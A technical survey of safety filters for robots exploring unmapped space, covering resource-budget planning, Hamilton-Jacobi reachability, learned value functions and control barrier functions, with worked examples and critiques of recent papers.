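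Consider a drone with 15 minutes of charge and one known charging pad. If it flies away from the pad in a straight line at constant speed and power, it must turn back after 7.5 minutes, however close the goal is. It can go further only if it discovers another pad on the way.

If the robot uses less of its limited resource on the way back, it has more left for the mission. Cherenson and colleagues therefore replace the fixed backup with a planner called ReRoot, which grows trees of possible paths outward from the renewal sets through known-free space and favours the paths that use the least of the resource. When the robot finds a new renewal set, ReRoot starts another tree there, and nearby branches can reconnect to it.

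They tested this on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft without satellite navigation. The limited resource was the accuracy of the aircraft's position estimate, which came from camera images. The error grew by 3 cm for every metre flown, until the aircraft reached a landmark and could reset it to zero. The aircraft also had to keep at least eight visual features in view, so bare stretches of field were unsafe. Since it could not hover, each renewal set was a circular orbit around a landmark.

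With an error budget of 9 m, the aircraft could fly 300 m between error resets. The direct route to the goal crossed a bare part of the field, so the monitor turned the aircraft back. The aircraft mapped more of the ground as it flew, returned to the start to reset its error, and then reached a landmark halfway across and finally the goal.

With a budget of 5 m, the aircraft could fly only about 167 m between resets, so the mission was impossible. It flew out until the monitor sent it home, reset its error and set off again, repeating this endlessly without violating a constraint.

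The budget version of the guarantee requires additional assumptions. The robot has to know how fast it uses up the resource, and the 3% error rate in the simulation was assumed. If the resource is battery charge, a headwind on the way back could make the prediction too optimistic, and a charging pad can't serve as a backup if another drone is using it.

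## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability: computing every state from which the robot can stay safe

A monitor based on committed trajectories depends on the backup controller its designer chose. If that controller only brakes, the monitor rejects every plan from which braking fails, even when the robot could swerve to safety. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* avoids this dependence by computing the best possible escape from every state. It produces the maximal safe set, up to numerical error, and a controller that keeps the robot inside it. This takes a lot of computation, which is a serious problem for a robot whose map keeps changing.

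### A game against the worst disturbance

The method starts from a function $c(x)$ that gives the robot's current safety margin in state $x$. The usual choice is the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside obstacles. In unmapped space, the frontier also counts as an obstacle surface.

The current margin ignores how the robot moves, so the method looks for the smallest margin the robot will meet in the future. That depends on two "players". The controller picks the input $u$ to keep the smallest margin as large as possible, and the disturbance $d$ works to make it as small as possible. With dynamics $\dot{x} = f(x,u,d)$, the outcome over the next $\tau$ seconds is the *value function*

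$$V(x,\tau) = \min_{d(\cdot)}\ \max_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{0 \le t \le \tau} c(x(t)).$$

The analysis treats wind as an opponent because a drone that can survive the worst wind within the stated limits can survive any other wind within them. It also lets the disturbance depend on the control input at the same instant, but not on later inputs. Derajić describes this as the conservative choice, because a strategy that works against an opponent with this information also works against one with less.

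A longer horizon includes more moments at which the margin could be small, so $V$ never increases as $\tau$ grows. Its limit $V(x)$ covers all future time. The maximal safe set consists of the states with $V(x) \ge 0$, and the inevitable collision states are those where $c(x) \ge 0$ but $V(x) < 0$.

For the robot on the line, the current margin is the distance $s$ to the frontier, and the best control is full braking, which uses up the stopping distance $v^2/(2a)$. The smallest future margin is therefore

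$$V = s - \frac{v^2}{2a} = 3 - \frac{2^2}{2 \cdot 2} = 2 \text{ m}.$$

This is the spare distance introduced in the background section. If the robot is at rest or moving away, its margin is smallest now, so $V = s$.

A disturbance lowers the value. Suppose a downhill slope could reduce the robot's braking by up to 0.5 m/s². In the worst case, the slope reduces it by the full 0.5 m/s² until the robot stops. The braking is then 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 1.33 m and the value is 1.67 m.

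### The equation behind the value function

Few robots have a formula like this one. For the others, a computer finds $V$ by solving the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*

$$\min\left\{\, H(x,\nabla V) - \frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau},\ \ c(x) - V \right\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0) = c(x),$$

where

$$H(x,\nabla V) = \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$$

is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise the value against the worst disturbance. If $H$ is negative, the value falls whatever the controller does.

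The equation requires both terms in the braces to be non-negative and at least one to be zero. Where the smallest margin is the present one, the second term is zero and $V = c$. Where it still lies ahead, the first term is zero, and $V$ changes with the horizon at the rate $H$. Once a longer horizon no longer changes $V$, the derivative with respect to $\tau$ disappears and leaves

$$\min\{\, H(x,\nabla V),\ c(x) - V \,\} = 0.$$

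The formula for the robot on the line satisfies this condition. As the robot approaches, full braking keeps the spare distance constant and no permitted input can increase it, so the first term is zero. The second term is the stopping distance, which is never negative.

A standard solver divides the state space into a grid and sets $V = c$ at every grid point. It then lengthens the horizon in small steps, each time adding $H$ times the step length to every value and lowering any value that exceeds $c$ to $c$. It stops when the values converge.

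The starting point matters because the final equation has other solutions. Derajić points out that any constant no larger than the lowest margin anywhere also satisfies it, because its gradient is zero. Such a solution contains no information about the obstacles.

### Leaving the planner alone until the last moment

With $V$ in hand, the monitor's rule is short. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, use the *least restrictive controller*

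$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{plan}}(x) & \text{if } V(x) > 0,\\ u^*(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $u_{\text{plan}}$ is the nominal planner's input and $u^*$ is the input that attains the maximum in $H$. The planner has full control inside the safe set. At the boundary, the monitor applies the input that does most to raise the value.

The robot on the line starts with a value of 2 m. If it holds 2 m/s, its value falls by 2 m each second, so it reaches the boundary after 1 second, when it is 1 m from the frontier. The monitor then applies full braking, and the robot stops at the frontier. Gatekeeper brakes at the same moment because its backup is the best escape here.

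In practice, the monitor should step in slightly early, while the value is still positive. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend this because values computed on a grid contain numerical errors. A threshold of 0.2 m would make the robot brake with 1.2 m left. A threshold also helps because a real monitor checks at intervals, and a robot moving at 2 m/s covers 0.1 m between checks made 20 times a second.

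### Recomputing the safe set as the map grows

A value function is valid only for the obstacles used to compute it. Bajcsy and colleagues extended the method to unmapped space by treating everything unseen as an obstacle, as the monitor usually does. The software first computes the safe set for a small region around the robot that is known to be free. The robot then drives under the least restrictive controller while its sensors add free space to the map. The software computes a new safe set for the larger map at regular intervals.

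In a static world, these updates can arrive late without making the robot unsafe, because known free space only grows and a state that was safe on the old map is still safe on the new one. A robot with an outdated safe set reaches the set's boundary more often than necessary, so the monitor also intervenes more often.

Their simulated test vehicle was a small car whose state consisted of its two position coordinates and its heading. It drove at 0.1 to 1 m/s, turned at up to 1 radian per second, and faced disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s in each direction. It could not stop, so parking was not available as a backup. A full computation of its safe set took 45.7 s on average when the car used a camera and a sampling-based planner, which builds a route from randomly chosen points.

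The first shortcut is a *warm start*. A new scan usually changes only a small part of the map, so most of the old values are nearly right. The software resets the value to the margin $c$ only in space that has just become free, and uses the old values as the starting point everywhere else.

Bajcsy and colleagues prove that the warm-started computation never counts an unsafe state as safe, though it may exclude some safe ones. The old value at any state is at most the old margin, which is at most the new margin because the free space has only grown. The computation therefore starts at or below the ordinary starting value at every state. Lowering the values that go into a step cannot raise the values that come out, so the computation also ends at or below the correct values.

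The second shortcut is to update values only where something may have changed:

1. List the grid states that have just become free, along with their neighbours.
2. Update the value of every state on the list by one small time step.
3. Remove the states whose value did not change.
4. Add the neighbours of those that remain, and repeat until the list is empty.

The change spreads outward from the newly seen space until it has no further effect. The table gives each update method's average time and the share of states that the local method wrongly excluded compared with the full computation.

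| Sensor and planner | Full computation | Warm start | Local updates | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, sampling-based | 45.7 s | 26.3 s | 0.6 s | 0.5% |
| Camera, spline-based | 51.7 s | 12.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.5% |
| Lidar, sampling-based | 21.1 s | 6.1 s | 1.1 s | 0.3% |
| Lidar, spline-based | 25.3 s | 3.8 s | 1.2 s | 0.2% |

In every combination, the car reached its goal without a collision. At top speed it travels about 0.6 m during the fastest of these updates, far less than the camera's 20 m range. It could travel 45 m during a full computation, so it would probably spend most of that time circling inside the old safe set.

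The guarantee rests on three strong assumptions for a real robot: nothing around it moves, its sensors make no errors within their range, and it knows its own state exactly. Bajcsy and colleagues also tested the method around a vision-based learned planner on a real robot, but they mapped the room beforehand and revealed the map piece by piece, because live mapping was slow and inaccurate. The update also requires that cells marked free in the map stay marked free. If a person steps into the corridor, the list in step 1 does not include the cells the person now occupies.

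### Why the grid becomes too large

The 2019 timings come from MATLAB code that ran without parallel processing. Jang and Xiao (2026) report that solving a three-state car problem from scratch takes 53 to 248 ms (*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*). Recomputing the full solution several times a second is now realistic for a robot this simple.

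Faster computers help much less when the robot's model has more state variables. A grid with $N$ points along each of $n$ state variables has $N^n$ points. With 50 points per variable, three variables need 125,000 points and six need about 16 billion. A common quadrotor model uses 13 numbers for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate, and would need about $10^{22}$ points. This growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*. Derajić puts the practical limit of grid solvers at about five or six state variables.

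Adding even one state variable greatly increases computing time. Derajić solved reachability problems for 20,000 local maps with a three-state car model in about 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. With a four-state model of a quadrotor at constant height, 16,000 maps took about 16.3 hours, even though the grid was coarser in every variable the two models shared.

### Learning the value function in advance

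If solving the equation is too slow for a moving robot, engineers can solve it beforehand for many example maps and train a neural network to reproduce the solutions. The robot then only has to run the network. Derajić developed several methods of this kind, including one for static surroundings that the robot discovers as it moves.

For the three-state car, the training maps came from a simulated warehouse. Each map covered a 6 by 6 m square around the robot, and a grid solver computed the value function for each. At runtime, a large network takes the latest map as input and outputs the roughly 3,600 weights of a much smaller network. The large network runs only when the map changes. The smaller network takes the robot's state as input and runs at every control step, 200 times a second in the simulations.

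The small network does not produce the value itself. Derajić uses the *residual form*

$$\hat{V}(x) = c(x) - \hat{r}(x), \qquad \hat{r}(x) \ge 0,$$

in which software computes the signed distance $c$ directly from the map and the network supplies only the correction $\hat{r}$. The network's last layer cannot output a negative number. The exact value function also has this form, because the smallest margin over all future time cannot exceed the present one, so the restriction rules out no correct answer.

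For the robot on the line, the exact correction is the stopping distance, which is 1 m at 2 m/s and does not depend on where the frontier is. The network therefore has to learn how the robot's motion reduces its margin, but not the shape of the obstacles.

### What the residual form guarantees

The predicted value is always negative inside an obstacle on the map, however badly the network has learned, because the signed distance is negative there and the correction can only lower it. The predicted safe set therefore never includes a state that the map shows as a collision.

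This does not make the set controlled-invariant. Suppose the network underestimates the stopping distance of the robot on the line as 0.6 m. The residual form still guarantees that the network classifies every position past the frontier as unsafe. But the monitor now brakes only when 0.6 m remains, and the robot crosses the frontier at about 1.3 m/s. The network has placed inevitable collision states in the safe set, which the residual form does not prevent.

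The guarantee also depends on the quality of the map. Derajić's method for static surroundings computes the signed distance only to observed obstacles, so it does not treat unknown space as blocked. The other monitors do, and their guarantee relies on it. Derajić's method instead assumes that new obstacles appear only near the edge of the sensing window, far enough away for the robot to avoid them.

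That assumption is plausible for the test car in open areas. The car drives at a constant 1 m/s and needs about 2 m to turn parallel to a flat wall, while a new obstacle should appear at least 2.95 m away. An inner corner between two shelves can require more room. An obstacle hidden behind another one can come into view at close range, which violates the assumption.

A robot that can avoid each new obstacle individually may be unable to avoid the new and old ones together. Derajić therefore notes that the software must either check whether the robot is still inside the safe set whenever the map changes or keep an extra margin.

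The residual form would work equally well with a signed distance that treats unknown cells as occupied, but the network would then need training maps that treat them the same way.

### Tests on a ground robot and a quadrotor

Derajić's filter treats the learned function as a control barrier function, so it limits how fast the function's value may fall instead of intervening only at the boundary of the safe set. In the ground-robot tests, the filter corrected the commands of a planner that checked only the distance to obstacles along its short-term plan.

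In the hardware test, a delivery robot drove at constant speed through ten random arrangements of static obstacles. It completed all ten with the filter and two with the same planner but no filter. The best unfiltered planner completed seven. That planner also used a learned value function, but only to limit where each short-term plan could end. The networks were trained entirely on simulated data.

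In one run, the learned value briefly fell below zero, so the robot was outside its predicted safe set. It did not hit anything, because the software had enlarged the obstacles by a safety margin and the filter quickly restored a positive value.

The quadrotor simulations were harder for the filter because the nominal controller flew straight toward the goal and ignored obstacles. Across 200 scenarios with ten cylinders each, the learned filter succeeded in 91.5%, compared with 58.5% for a hand-tuned filter built from the signed distance. When the cylinders had radii absent from the training data, the learned filter succeeded in 90.5% of scenarios and the hand-tuned one in 45%.

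The failures included collisions and runs in which the drone did not reach the goal in time. The method is a large improvement over the hand-tuned filter, but it fails in almost a tenth of scenarios, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that a reachability computation is meant to give.

Derajić also trained a network that predicts the value directly, without the residual form. It succeeded in 90.5% of the original quadrotor scenarios and 88.5% of those with new cylinder sizes, and it completed all ten hardware runs. In these tests, most of the benefit came from learning the value function, and the residual form added little to the success rate, though it rules out one kind of error.

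### Thirteen states without a grid

Networks that learn from a grid solver can handle only as many state variables as the solver can. Derajić's most recent method, VertexCBF, replaces the solver with a search. It applies to robots whose inputs enter the dynamics linearly and have fixed limits, such as a maximum thrust. For these robots, some corner of the permitted input range always attains the maximum in $H$. For the robot on the line, the corners are full acceleration and full braking.

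To estimate the value of a state, the search simulates sequences of corner inputs and picks the one whose smallest margin is largest. It handles each state separately, so it needs only a scattered sample of states instead of a grid. The number of possible sequences grows very fast with the number of steps. An underwater vehicle with six inputs has 64 corners, which gives too many sequences to try over 40 steps, so the search kept only 800 partial sequences after each step.

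The search underestimates the value if it drops the best sequence, and overestimates it if it stops before an unavoidable collision. When the 40 steps covered only 0.8 s, less time than the underwater vehicle needs to brake, 3.9% of the states that the trained network classified as safe led to a violation. When the 40 steps covered 4 s, 1.2% did.

The network learns from these estimates and, for most systems, also from a penalty for violating the variational inequality. The penalty alone is unreliable. Even on an inverted pendulum, which has just two state variables, training without the estimates usually ended in one of the useless constant solutions.

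Derajić tested the method on 15 systems with 2 to 13 state variables. For each system, simulations started from states in the predicted safe set and used the controller derived from the learned function. The average share of simulations that violated the constraint was below 1.2% for every system, including 1.1% for the 13-state quadrotor. On seven smaller systems, which had a grid solution for comparison, the predicted and true safe sets overlapped by 93% to 99.8%.

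Training on corner inputs gave a much more reliable safe set where safety requires an early, extreme reaction. For a landing rocket, 1.2% of the states in that set led to a violation, compared with 56% when training used sequences sampled from the whole input range.

These results show that learned value functions can work well beyond the limits of a grid, but on a simpler problem than exploration. Each network handles one fixed constraint, such as a single obstacle of known shape, and the method ignores disturbances. A version that adapts to new maps would need search results for every training map. Some exponential growth also remains, because each additional input doubles the number of corners.

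### Pushing the errors to the cautious side

Ordinary training penalises a network equally for rejecting a safe state and for accepting an unsafe one, although the first error delays the robot and the second may cause a crash. Jang and Xiao retrained Derajić's method for static surroundings on their own family of obstacles, and in every scene they found unsafe states that it classified as safe. Up to 2.7% of simulated runs ended in a collision.

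They also prove that training on the variational inequality is biased. Without disturbances, a function that starts from the right margin and satisfies the inequality at almost every state can still be too high, but never too low. A network that fits the inequality almost perfectly may therefore overestimate the safe set.

Their alternative drops the requirement that the function equal the true value. They look for a function $W$ that never exceeds the margin $c$. Wherever $W \ge 0$, some control input must also be able to keep $W$ from falling. A robot that starts with $W \ge 0$ and applies that input keeps $W \ge 0$, and since the margin is at least $W$, it stays clear of obstacles. Every state with $W \ge 0$ is therefore safe over the chosen horizon, even if $W$ is a poor approximation of the true value. Training rewards the network for making $W \ge 0$ at as many states as possible and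 penalises it where every input would make $W$ fall.

In nine obstacle settings for a three-state car, the network never classified an unsafe state as safe, within the accuracy of the grid used for checking, and no simulated run ended in a collision. It still correctly classified 96.7% to 99.9% of the safe states. Six competing methods each failed in at least one setting.

A 10-state quadrotor collided in 0.004% to 0.16% of runs. The network was most conservative among dense obstacles, where it classified as safe only 79% of the states in a reference safe set.

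Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee, because training only encourages the network to satisfy the condition on $W$. The network also failed in some crowded scenes. It accepts at most six disks near the robot and merges any others into larger disks, which cover more space than the obstacles do. Unknown space surrounds an exploring robot on most sides, so covering all of it with six disks would probably leave the robot little room to move.

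## Control barrier functions: limiting how fast the robot may approach danger

The least restrictive controller from reachability analysis passes the planner's commands through unchanged until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, then replaces them completely. A *control barrier function* gives a more gradual filter by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. The limit tightens as the margin gets smaller, so the robot starts to slow down before it reaches the edge. The filter solves one small optimisation problem per control cycle and needs no grid over the state space, but the designer has to find a suitable function, which is hard for a robot with limited braking and an incomplete map.

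### The barrier condition

Barrier methods usually assume dynamics in which the input enters linearly,

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u.$$

Let $h(x)$ be a smooth function that is non-negative on the states the robot should stay in and negative elsewhere. As the robot moves, $h$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{h} = \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big),$$

which the filter can compute from the current state and a proposed input.

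Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call $h$ a control barrier function if, in every state, some permitted input achieves $\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$. Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. A common choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with a positive constant $\gamma$, which gives the *barrier condition*

$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h.$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 per second and $h$ is a distance, a robot with 2 m of margin may let it shrink at up to 2 m/s. With 0.5 m left, the limit is 0.5 m/s, and with none left, the margin must not shrink.

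This is enough to keep the robot in the safe set forever. If the margin shrank as fast as the condition allows, it would follow

$$h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t},$$

which approaches zero but never reaches it. A margin that obeys the condition cannot fall below this curve, so it stays positive if it starts positive. A robot that starts exactly at the edge needs $\dot{h} \ge 0$ there, so it cannot cross.

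Nagumo proved in the 1940s that the requirement at the edge is enough for safety on its own. But *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) points out that controllers built only on this requirement are discontinuous and may *chatter*, jumping rapidly between commands. Some earlier barrier methods instead required $\dot{h} \ge 0$ throughout the safe set. The robot on the line would then have to brake fully whenever it moved toward the frontier, even from 100 m away, because only full braking stops its spare distance from shrinking.

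### The closest safe input

The barrier condition usually leaves a whole range of inputs open. The filter picks the one closest to the planner's input $u_{\text{nom}}$ by solving

$$\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot (f + g u) \ge -\gamma h, \quad u \in U,$$

where $U$ is the set of permitted inputs. The cost is quadratic and the barrier condition is linear in $u$. If the input limits are linear too, this is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. With a single barrier condition and no input limits, there is even a formula for the answer. An input that meets the condition passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds the smallest correction that makes the two sides of the condition equal.

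When a velocity-controlled robot drives diagonally toward a wall, the filter reduces the part of the velocity that points at the wall and leaves the part along the wall unchanged, so the robot slides past. Gatekeeper would have to either follow the diagonal plan or run the backup.

### The robot on the line, with a barrier

The robot is again $s = 3$ m from the frontier at $v = 2$ m/s and can brake at $a = 2$ m/s². Its input $u$ is its acceleration toward the frontier, so full braking is $u = -2$.

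The obvious barrier is the distance itself, $h = s$. Its rate of change is $\dot{h} = -v$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \gamma s.$$

The input does not appear in the condition, so the filter cannot command braking. With $\gamma = 1$, the condition holds at 2 m/s even if the robot accelerates as hard as it can. At 4 m/s, the condition fails and no input can restore it at that instant.

The *relative degree* of $h$ is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears. The basic barrier condition needs relative degree one. For a robot that controls its acceleration, distance has relative degree two, so $h = s$ does not work, though it would if the robot could set its speed directly.

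The spare distance $h = s - v^2/(2a)$ solves the problem because it includes the speed. Its rate of change is

$$\dot{h} = -v - \frac{v}{a}u,$$

and solving the barrier condition for $u$ gives

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The robot has $h = 2$ m. With $\gamma = 1$, the acceleration limit is $2(1 - 1) = 0$ m/s², so the robot may hold its speed for the moment but not accelerate. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit is $2(0.5 - 1) = -1$ m/s², so the robot must brake at half strength. A smaller $\gamma$ therefore makes the filter act earlier. The table also shows where the filter begins to slow a robot approaching at a steady 2 m/s.

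| $\gamma$ (per second) | Braking begins at | Highest acceleration allowed at 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 m | −1 m/s² |
| 1 | 3 m | 0 m/s² |
| 2 | 2 m | 2 m/s² |

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the planner keeps commanding 2 m/s. The filter brakes gently at first and then harder. After 1 second, the robot is moving at about 1.4 m/s and is 1.2 m from the frontier. It then keeps slowing as it gets closer and never reaches the frontier. Under gatekeeper, the robot would still be moving at 2 m/s after 1 second, 1 m from the frontier, and would then brake fully. As $\gamma$ grows, the barrier filter's behaviour approaches gatekeeper's.

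### Limited brakes

At the edge of the safe set, the limit on $u$ is exactly $-a$, which is full braking. Because the barrier's formula includes the braking limit, the robot can always meet the condition inside the set without exceeding its input limits.

Other barriers can demand more than the robot has. Ames and colleagues' 2019 overview also describes *exponential barrier functions*, a general remedy for high relative degree. For $h = s$, the method introduces a second function, $\nu = p_1 s - v$, and applies the barrier condition to that function with its own constant $p_2$. The input now appears:

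$$u \le p_2(p_1 s - v) - p_1 v.$$

With both constants equal to 1, the limit for our robot is again −1 m/s². But a robot 6 m from the frontier and moving at 6 m/s has $\nu = 0$, so it still counts as safe under this method, and the condition requires it to brake at 6 m/s². The robot can brake at only 2 m/s² and would need 9 m to stop, so it is already in an inevitable collision state.

A smaller $p_1$ avoids this. For a robot with a top speed of 6 m/s, $p_1 = 1/3$ keeps the required braking within 2 m/s². But it also limits the robot to 1 m/s when it is 3 m from the frontier, although it could stop safely from almost 3.5 m/s.

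*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general pattern. Systematic methods exist for constructing controlled-invariant sets when inputs are unlimited, but input limits make the construction difficult. The general solution is then the value function from reachability analysis, which suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Engineers can also train a network to approximate the value function and use the approximation as a barrier, as Derajić did.

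Another way to build in the limits is to start from an evasive manoeuvre that the robot can certainly perform. In a construction that Ames and colleagues present, the barrier's value at a state is the smallest margin the robot would have during the manoeuvre if it started from that state. For the robot on the line, the manoeuvre is full braking and the smallest margin is the distance left after stopping, which again gives $s - v^2/(2a)$. Few manoeuvres give such a simple formula, so the filter usually has to simulate them.

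### Barriers on a growing map

If the designer knows every obstacle in advance, software can compute the barrier before the robot sets off. *Online Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions with Local Occupancy Grid Maps* (2025) addresses the case where the software must build the barrier during the run, from a small grid centred on the robot.

A barrier function can be built from a *signed distance field*, a map of the same signed distance that reachability analysis uses as its safety margin. *OGM-CBF* (Raja, Mökkönen and Ghabcheloo, 2024) smooths this field and builds a single barrier from it, so one condition covers any number of obstacles of any shape. Because the field comes from an accumulated occupancy grid, the barrier also covers obstacles that the robot has passed and can no longer see.

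The safety proof assumes that $h$ changes smoothly, but a new scan can change the map during the run and make $h$ jump. Suppose a filter considers only known obstacles, and a robot moving at 3 m/s rounds a corner and detects a box 1 m ahead. Stopping takes 2.25 m, so the spare distance drops at once from a large value to −1.25 m. The barrier condition then requires more braking than the robot can produce.

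A second barrier at the frontier prevents this kind of jump. The box was in unseen space before the scan, and the robot was already keeping its stopping distance from all unseen space. If nothing moves and the sensors make no errors, each new scan can only expand the known-free space, so any jump in the margin is a harmless increase.

### A drone with two barriers

Paudel, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots*, applied this idea to a small quadrotor. Mapping and planning left little spare capacity on its onboard computer, a Raspberry Pi 4B, so they wanted a filter that needs almost no computation.

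The software keeps two distance fields, $\phi_1$ to the nearest obstacle and $\phi_2$ to the nearest sizeable patch of unknown cells. It ignores patches of fewer than 25 cells as mapping noise. The drone must stay at least 0.35 m from both. Each barrier is

$$h_i = \tanh\big(2(\phi_i - 0.35)\big),$$

where the tanh function keeps the value between −1 and 1 without changing its sign.

The drone flies at constant height, and the model treats its horizontal velocity as the input. Each barrier condition then allows all velocities on one side of a straight line in the plane of possible velocities. With two conditions, there are four cases: the planner's velocity violates neither, only the obstacle condition, only the frontier condition, or both. Paudel and colleagues derive a formula for each case, and the hardest requires solving two linear equations with two unknowns.

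The model omits the time a real drone needs to change its velocity. This matters little here because the software capped the speed at 0.20 m/s, and a drone that brakes at 2 m/s² stops from that speed within 1 cm. From 2 m/s it would need 1 m, far more than the 0.35 m margin, so the filter would need a barrier function that depends on speed.

The filter also adjusts the frontier constant $\gamma_2$ during flight, from 0.2 where many nearby cells are unknown to 1.0 where the surroundings are fully mapped. The barrier condition implies that lowering $\gamma_2$ tightens the frontier constraint, so the drone must approach unknown space more slowly when more of its surroundings are unmapped. At 0.55 m from the frontier, it may fly straight toward unknown space at up to 0.22 m/s if $\gamma_2 = 1.0$, but at only 0.04 m/s if $\gamma_2 = 0.2$. Paudel and colleagues write the opposite, that the low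 value relaxes the constraint and lets the drone approach unexplored space.

A lower constant relaxes the constraint only when $h_2$ is already negative, where it lets the drone retreat more slowly. The error does not affect the safety proof, which holds for any positive constant. It probably had little effect in the simulations either, where $\gamma_2$ averaged 0.93.

In those simulations, the drone explored 82 m² in two minutes with the filter and 56 m² with the same type of planner alone. Paudel and colleagues credit the filter with moderating the planner's strong repulsion from obstacles and frontiers. But the filter they describe passes on every velocity that meets both conditions, including one that backs away from a wall unnecessarily. Different planner settings or chance may explain the difference in area explored. The filtered drone also broke the obstacle margin in 11 control cycles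 and the frontier margin in 66, compared with 0 and 56 for the unfiltered drone.

They then flew the real drone three times in a hall with obstacles. Each flight was planned to last up to 120 seconds but ended early, either because the battery ran low or because the operator stepped in when the drone came too close to something. The drone touched no obstacles. Its smallest clearance was 0.25 m, less than the 0.35 m margin but more than its 0.22 m radius.

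The frontier barrier did worse, falling below zero in all three flights, to −0.42, −0.97 and −0.72. The two lowest values correspond to the drone's centre being about 0.7 m and 0.1 m inside space that the map labeled unknown. The theory rules this out if the drone starts with both barriers non-negative, follows its velocity commands exactly and has a consistent map. Any of these assumptions may have failed. For example, the camera faced forward, so the drone may have started with unknown cells close beside or behind it. The flights show that the filter runs on cheap hardware, but not that it keeps a drone out of unmapped space.

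### Combining recent scans

A robot can also build its barrier directly from its latest scans, as in *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (Safari and Hoagg, 2024). Each scan $k$ produces a function $b_k$ that is non-negative only where the scan shows free space. To build $b_k$, the software starts with a disk slightly smaller than the sensor's range. For each point the laser hits, it removes an ellipse that stretches from just in front of that point to the edge of the range. The ellipse also removes the hidden space behind the obstacle, so unseen space counts as blocked without a separate frontier barrier.

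A place is safe if at least one recent scan shows it as free, which suggests using the largest of the recent functions as the barrier. The maximum has kinks where one function overtakes another, and the barrier condition needs a smooth function. Safari and Hoagg therefore use the *soft maximum*

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(\frac{e^{\kappa z_1} + \dots + e^{\kappa z_N}}{N}\right).$$

The soft maximum never exceeds the true maximum of $z_1, \dots, z_N$, so it marks a place as safe only if at least one scan does. It falls short of the true maximum by at most $(\log N)/\kappa$, which is at most 0.04 with three functions and $\kappa = 30$. A larger $\kappa$ classifies less free space as unsafe but makes the barrier change more sharply near the kinks.

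This leaves the jump when a new scan replaces the oldest one. Safari and Hoagg blend the two in the last term of the soft maximum,

$$\eta\, b_k + (1 - \eta)\, b_{k-N},$$

where $\eta$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 before the next scan arrives. The blend can be non-negative only if at least one of the two scans shows the place as free, so the barrier stays correct throughout the change.

The method uses each scan for a while, so the free space in that scan must stay free until the blend has removed it. This holds in a static building. If obstacles can move at up to speed $\bar{v}$, the software has to exclude a disk of radius $\bar{v}(N+1)T$ around every detected point from the free space, where $T$ is the time between scans. With scans every 0.2 s and $N = 3$, a person walking at 1.5 m/s requires a radius of 1.2 m. Reducing $N$ to 1 shrinks the radius to 0.6 m, but the robot retains less of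 what it has seen. In a crowd, the disks may leave no free space, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

This version puts no limits on the input. The follow-up by Safari and Hoagg (2024), *Safe Navigation in Unmapped Environments for Robotic Systems with Input Constraints*, adds limits by having the filter choose a signal that makes the acceleration change gradually, instead of the acceleration itself. The acceleration then becomes part of the state, and its limits become further safety conditions. A *soft minimum* combines these conditions with the map barrier into one function.

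The proof assumes that the new signal has some influence on the combined function wherever that function is about to turn negative. This assumption can fail when the brakes are nearly at their limit. Braking harder would improve the obstacle term but worsen the input-limit term, and where the two effects cancel, the signal has no influence. It is therefore still necessary to check that the robot can brake hard enough.

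In their simulation, a ground robot with a laser range of 5 m reached all three goals and stayed within its limits of 3 m/s and 6 m/s². These are easy conditions, since the robot can stop from top speed in 0.75 m.

### Backup barriers

*Backup control barrier functions* get around the input limits by using the backup controller from the committed-trajectory methods. The designer again supplies a backup controller and a backup set, here the states where some function $h_b$ is non-negative. The filter simulates the backup controller from the current state $x$ for a time $T$. Let $\varphi_b(\theta, x)$ be the simulated state after $\theta$ seconds. The barrier is then

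$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\, h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\big) \Big\}.$$

It is non-negative exactly when the backup stays safe along the way and ends in the backup set. This defines a safe set implicitly, so the filter can test whether any given state belongs to the set without an explicit description of its shape. The set is controlled-invariant under the real input limits because the backup controller keeps the robot in it using only permitted inputs.

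Kim and colleagues explain that this filter uses the backup only to construct the safety conditions. The robot executes the solution of the quadratic program, which may be a small correction that is very different from the backup.

The program needs the gradient of $h_I$, that is, how the whole simulated escape would change if the robot's current state were slightly different. This calculation becomes expensive for models with many state variables. Singletary and colleagues avoid it by mixing the two commands instead of solving a program:

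$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{nom}} + \lambda\, u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\, h_I\}}.$$

Far from danger, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the planner's command passes through almost unchanged. At the edge of the safe set, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control. For the robot on the line with 2 m to spare and $\beta = 1$ per metre, $\lambda$ is about 0.14, so a command to hold speed becomes braking at 0.27 m/s².

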